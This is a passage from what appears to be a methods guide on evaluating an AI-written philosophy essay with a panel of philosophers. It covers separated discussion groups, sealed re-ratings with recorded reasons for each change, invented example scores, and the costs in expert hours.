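| 6. Hold discussions in separate groups | One persuasive mistake reaches the whole panel | Evidence from factual questions; inference for philosophy |
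| 7. Seal the second ratings, with a cause for each change | Deference passes for persuasion | Evidence for a second private rating; recording causes is an inference |
| 8. Combine the ratings and report both rounds | Readers count persuaded colleagues as independent support | Inference |

### The argument and the panel

Suppose an AI system has written an essay about personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. The essay describes a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. It argues as follows:

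1. The person on Mars has your memories and will carry out your plans.
2. When you want to survive, all you want is for someone to have your memories and carry out your plans.
3. So anyone who has your memories and will carry out your plans is you.
4. So the person on Mars is you, and you survive the trip.

Step 3 doesn't follow. If the machine built two copies, both would have your memories and carry out your plans, but they would be two different people, so they couldn't both be you. Adding "provided nobody else does" could repair step 3, but the essay has no such condition.

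The organiser recruits twelve philosophers, three from each of four camps. One camp holds that a person continues as long as their psychology does, another that a person is a living body, a third that a person is a soul, and the fourth that identity isn't what matters in survival. The organiser randomly assigns one member of each camp to each of three groups, so that no camp has a majority in any group. Marcoci and colleagues treat differences in age, background and training as a practical stand-in for differences in how reviewers think. The organiser can also select for different views directly, since many philosophers have published theirs.

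There is some evidence that discussion helps mixed groups more. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small AI models from three companies rate 100 machine learning papers and then discuss them in threes. The groups' agreed ratings were closer to the human reviewers' verdicts than the average of the models' first ratings was. Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. But philosophers of the same school differ from one another far more than copies of a model do, so this is only weak evidence for recruiting across schools.

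Before anyone reads the essay, the organiser registers the question "How well does the argument, as written, withstand the strongest objection you can find?" A score of 0 means an objection defeats it completely, 50 means the panellist can't decide whether it withstands the objection, and 100 means there is no serious objection. The main result is the unweighted mean of the panellists' scores. The organiser also asks each panellist how likely it is that a person would survive such a trip.

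The panellists then read the essay alone, disclose any AI use, and submit a score with written reasons. They agree not to discuss the essay outside their group until the second ratings are in. In *A Delphi Study to Strengthen Research-Methods Training in Undergraduate Psychology Programs*, some participants said they had changed their ratings after talking to colleagues or students between rounds. The organiser can't prevent such conversations but can ask panellists about them.

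### The first ratings

Here are the invented first-round scores:

| | Psychology | Body | Soul | Identity isn't what matters | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Group 2 | 70 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Group 3 | 85 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 50 |

The panel's mean is 50, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The highest and lowest group means differ by 10 points, which isn't meaningful yet because the panelists haven't spoken to each other. Dividing these twelve scores into three groups at random would produce an average gap of about 17 points.

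The three philosophers who believe that a person continues as long as their psychology does gave the argument an average score of 78, and the other nine gave it an average of 41. If these three also thought beforehand that a person would survive the trip, their high scores may partly reflect their agreement with the conclusion. The organiser should check whether this difference shrinks after discussion.

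### Discussion in three separate groups

The best evidence for separate groups comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), in which 5,180 people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone answered eight questions alone, agreed on answers to four of them in groups of five, and then answered all eight alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

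Unlike the reef and replication studies, this experiment shows how much people gain from reconsidering their answers without discussion. On the four questions nobody discussed, the crowd's average improved by less than 3 percent. Discussion made people's answers more alike within groups but less alike between groups. Averaging second answers from people in different groups gave 26 percent less error than averaging the same number from people who had talked to one another. This supports keeping groups apart, but the groups had only a minute per question, and the questions had correct answers.

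In the invented case, each group has an hour and its own facilitator, so that nobody carries an objection from one group to another. The facilitator gives the group its members' written reasons without names or scores. An IDEA exercise would also show the scores, but these give people a number to move toward. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, a comparison of surveys and Delphi studies, warns that even anonymous feedback can press panellists toward the majority and suppress legitimate dissent. Withholding the scores is therefore a reasonable precaution, though its benefit here is inferred. Panellists can still often tell from the discussion who is in the minority.

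### Recording what caused each change

After the discussion, each panellist privately enters a second score. Anyone whose score has changed divides the change among these causes:

- an objection or reply from a colleague, which the panellist must state
- something the panellist noticed alone
- a misreading of the essay or the question
- a colleague's expertise, or the number of colleagues who disagreed
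- no cause the panellist can identify

For example, a panellist whose score drops from 80 to 40 might attribute 30 points to the two-copies objection and 10 to the confidence of a colleague who knows the subject better. Panellists who keep their scores explain why the objections they heard didn't change their minds.

Cooper and colleagues used a simpler version, in which raters who revised a rating explained why in a comment. In *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) sorted a larger set of explanations, 2,298 reasons that patients and health professionals gave for changing their scores in three Delphi surveys about cancer. The most common reason was having had time to reflect (482 mentions). Another 424 fell under what the researchers call vicarious thinking, including 291 that came from seeing other participants' scores.

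Goulão, Morris and colleagues (2023) surveyed people about involving patients in planning the analysis of clinical trials, and also asked them to explain changes to their ratings (*Involving patients and the public In sTatistIcal Analysis pLans (INITIAL)*). Of the 223 explanations, 95 cited new experiences or the participant's own reflection, 83 cited other people's responses, and 43 gave no specific reason. The questionnaire showed participants the average ratings of each group, such as statisticians or patients, but not the reasons for them, so many of the 83 changes were probably deference, which those participants were willing to admit.

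But panellists may be wrong about why they changed their judgments. In one of the mock grant panels that Pier and colleagues filmed, a reviewer improved a score from 5 to 3, mentioned a colleague who had listed the application's strengths, and admitted having been too harsh. The colleague's points may have persuaded the reviewer, or the reviewer may not have wanted to remain the harshest of the three. Perhaps the reviewer couldn't have said which. The organiser can at least compare a panellist's stated cause with their first-round reasons.

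The form shouldn't imply that deferring to another panellist is wrong. Lalumera (2015), in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, describes a dispute among philosophers about what experts should do when an equally competent colleague disagrees with them. Some think experts should keep their belief, some that they should change it if certain conditions hold, and some that they should suspend judgment. A panellist may therefore defer on principle, but the organiser still needs to know, because the new score adds no separate assessment of the argument.

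### Reading the second ratings

The groups could end up agreeing with one another or not. The scores below are in the same order as in the first table:

| | First round | Second round: groups agree | Second round: groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80, 30, 40, 70 | 40, 30, 20, 30 | 75, 60, 65, 80 |
| Group 2 | 70, 35, 45, 30 | 30, 20, 20, 30 | 30, 25, 30, 15 |
| Group 3 | 85, 40, 45, 30 | 50, 30, 30, 30 | 65, 50, 55, 50 |
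| Group means | 55, 45, 50 | 30, 25, 35 | 70, 25, 55 |
| Panel mean | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Spread across the panel | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Typical spread within a group | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Gap between highest and lowest group means | 10 | 10 | 45 |

**The groups agree for the same reason.** Suppose one person in each group had scored the argument 30 in the first round and written down the two-copies objection. Those three people keep their scores, and the other nine lower theirs by a total of 240 points, attributing 210 to the objection and 30 to their colleagues' confidence.

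The organiser can report that three people, not twelve, found the objection before speaking to anyone. Three groups then each had an hour to find a good reply in separate discussions, and none did. The philosophers who favour the psychological view now give an average of 40 and the others 27, so the difference between them has fallen from 38 points to 13. Panellists who liked the conclusion could apparently still accept an objection to the argument.

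**The panel agrees only after discussion.** Now suppose the scores in both rounds are the same as before, but only the panellist in group 2 had written down the objection. In groups 1 and 3, a well-known specialist had scored the argument 30 and called it hopeless without explaining why. The panellists in group 2 attribute their changes, 80 points in all, to the objection. Those in groups 1 and 3, whose changes total 160 points, attribute them to the specialist's expertise or cannot identify a cause.

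The panel's spread has again fallen from 20 points to 8, and its mean from 50 to 30. An organiser with only the scores couldn't tell this panel from the previous one, because people converge whether they follow a specialist or accept an objection. But the recorded causes differ. If the organiser counts only the points that panellists attributed to the objection, the mean falls to 32.5 on the previous panel but only to about 43 on this one. These adjusted means depend on how well people can explain their own changes, so the organiser should treat them as a warning sign and not as corrected verdicts.

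On this panel, the organiser should report that the objection was discovered once and that two groups lowered their scores without giving a reason. The verdict may still be right, because specialists sometimes see a flaw before they can explain it. The organiser could ask both specialists to explain themselves in writing.

**The groups reach different verdicts.** In the last column of the table, the typical spread within a group has fallen from 19 points to 7, and the gap between groups has grown from 10 to 45, much as the mock grant panels moved apart after discussion. The panel's overall mean and spread are the same as before discussion, so readers of a report that gave only those two figures would miss both changes.

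The written reasons may explain the gap. Suppose all three groups discussed the two-copies objection. Group 1 decided that any sensible reader would add "provided nobody else does" to step 3, group 2 insisted on judging the essay as written, and group 3 couldn't decide. The groups then disagree mainly about how far a reader should repair the argument, even though the registered question asked about the argument as written. The organiser should report the three verdicts separately and could ask for two new scores, one for the original argument and one for the repaired version. If a single large group had discussed the essay, it might have settled on one of these readings, and nobody would have known that it could just as easily have settled on another.

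### Why separate groups are not fully independent

Three groups that never communicate can still make the same mistake, because they all read the same essay and their members studied many of the same books. If the correlation between the groups' errors is 0.5, three groups are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent groups.

Shared background matters less when the groups agree on an objection that anyone can check. All three panellists who found the two-copies objection may have learned it from the same textbook, but it is still a good objection to step 3.

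### Giving the groups different texts

Giving the groups different texts could make their errors less alike. Group 1 could read the original essay, group 2 the essay with a strong case against its conclusion, and group 3 only the four numbered steps in neutral wording. If group 3 notices the gap in step 3 and group 1 misses it, the essay's prose may have hidden the gap. This suggestion is an inference from experiments in which wording changed philosophers' answers.

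Whoever rewrites the argument in neutral wording may accidentally repair or damage it, so at least two people should compare the rewritten steps with the original essay. If a group has read the opposing case, objections that appear in it don't count as the group's own discoveries. The opposing case could also contain a persuasive mistake.

An organiser can't reliably measure the effect of wording from a single argument. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has four people, the difference between two groups' first-round means has a standard error of about 14 points, so even a 20-point difference could easily be due to chance. An organiser with several arguments can rotate the versions so that each group reads some arguments in every version. Over twelve arguments, the standard error would fall to about 4 points if panellists' errors on different arguments were unrelated.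 Rotation also prevents one unusually harsh group from making one version look bad.

The organiser can also recruit a later panel to test whether the recorded reasons are persuasive without the people who gave them. Four new philosophers read the essay and score it privately. They then read the first panel's objections and replies, without names or scores and with each point listed once however many people made it, and score the essay again. In a Delphi experiment, Meijering and Tobi (2016) similarly gave some experts only the other experts' reasons, and gave others summary statistics as well.

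If the new panel moves from about 50 to about 30, the written reasons are probably enough to explain the first panel's change. If it stays near 50, the first panel may have been deferring, or the list may have left out what made an objection convincing. The new philosophers' first scores also add four judgments that the first panel didn't influence.

### Costs in expert hours

For an essay of a few thousand words, each panellist might need three hours: 15 minutes for the instructions and the question about their existing view, 90 minutes to read the essay and write the first rating, an hour for the discussion, and 15 minutes for the second rating. That is 36 expert hours for the panel. The three facilitators would need about two hours each, and the organiser perhaps 20 hours. These are rough estimates, and a difficult essay could easily take twice as long.

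Discussion accounts for a third of the panel's time. The mock grant panels spent about 15 minutes on each application, so a panel of twelve used about three expert hours discussing each one, compared with twelve expert hours here. Meeting remotely saves travel, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend remote elicitation in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* to keep the protocol affordable.

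A competition with a hundred essays couldn't use the full design for all of them, because that would take 3,600 expert hours. Two judges could each spend half an hour screening every essay, which would take 100 hours in total, and the full panel could then assess the best five in another 180 hours. A later panel of four would add about ten hours per essay. When the stakes are low, sealed ratings with written reasons and no discussion would take about 21 hours per essay and still preserve the first-round judgments.

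### Do numbers misrepresent philosophical judgment?

A philosopher may think an argument fails in an interesting way, but a score of 30 doesn't record that. Two panellists can also give the same score for unrelated reasons. The mean is even harder to interpret, because averaging treats the difference between 20 and 30 as being as important as the difference between 70 and 80. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may not share reference points for their scores.

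The invented panel gives this objection some support, because a reader who saw only the mean would miss a change in the balance of opinion. When the groups reach different verdicts, the mean stays at 50, but the number of panellists who score the argument above 50, and so think it more likely than not to survive, rises from four to six. The number below 50 falls from eight to four, and the other two are undecided.

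The organiser should publish every score and check whether the result holds when the scores are reduced to "fails", "undecided" and "survives". If it doesn't, the report shouldn't lead with the mean. The most useful part of the report is likely to be the list of objections, with a note of who found each one before discussion and whether anyone answered it. The scores are still useful because they show better than prose which panellists changed their judgments and by how much, so the organiser knows whom to ask for an explanation.

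### Do small groups silence the best critic?

Because the twelve philosophers work in separate groups of four, if only one of them notices the gap in step 3, the eight in the other groups never hear about it. If each philosopher has a 10 percent chance of noticing the gap, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of the twelve does, but only a 34 percent chance that someone in a particular group does. On a single large panel, anyone who noticed the gap could tell everyone else.

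A mathematical model in *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) strengthens this objection. In the model, people choose between two options, and the better one has more pieces of evidence in its favour. Each person starts with a random sample of the evidence. Those who disagree with the majority reveal whatever supports their own view, and everyone then counts the evidence again. In one example with three people, two favour the better option until the third reveals two pieces of evidence against it, and all three end up choosing the worse one. Larger groups are more likely to reveal all the evidence and return to the better option.

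A group of four may therefore hear one side's best point and miss the reply. But the people in this model weigh every piece of evidence equally and never defer to a famous colleague, so the model leaves out the main danger of a large discussion.

The organiser can delay the exchange between groups instead of forbidding it. After everyone has sealed a second rating, each group reads the other groups' objections and replies. Each panellist then submits a third private rating. If this takes an hour, it adds twelve expert hours. Every written objection reaches all twelve philosophers, and the organiser still knows which groups found it without help. On the panel where two groups had followed a specialist, those groups would see the two-copies objection for the first time and could decide whether it justifies their low scores.
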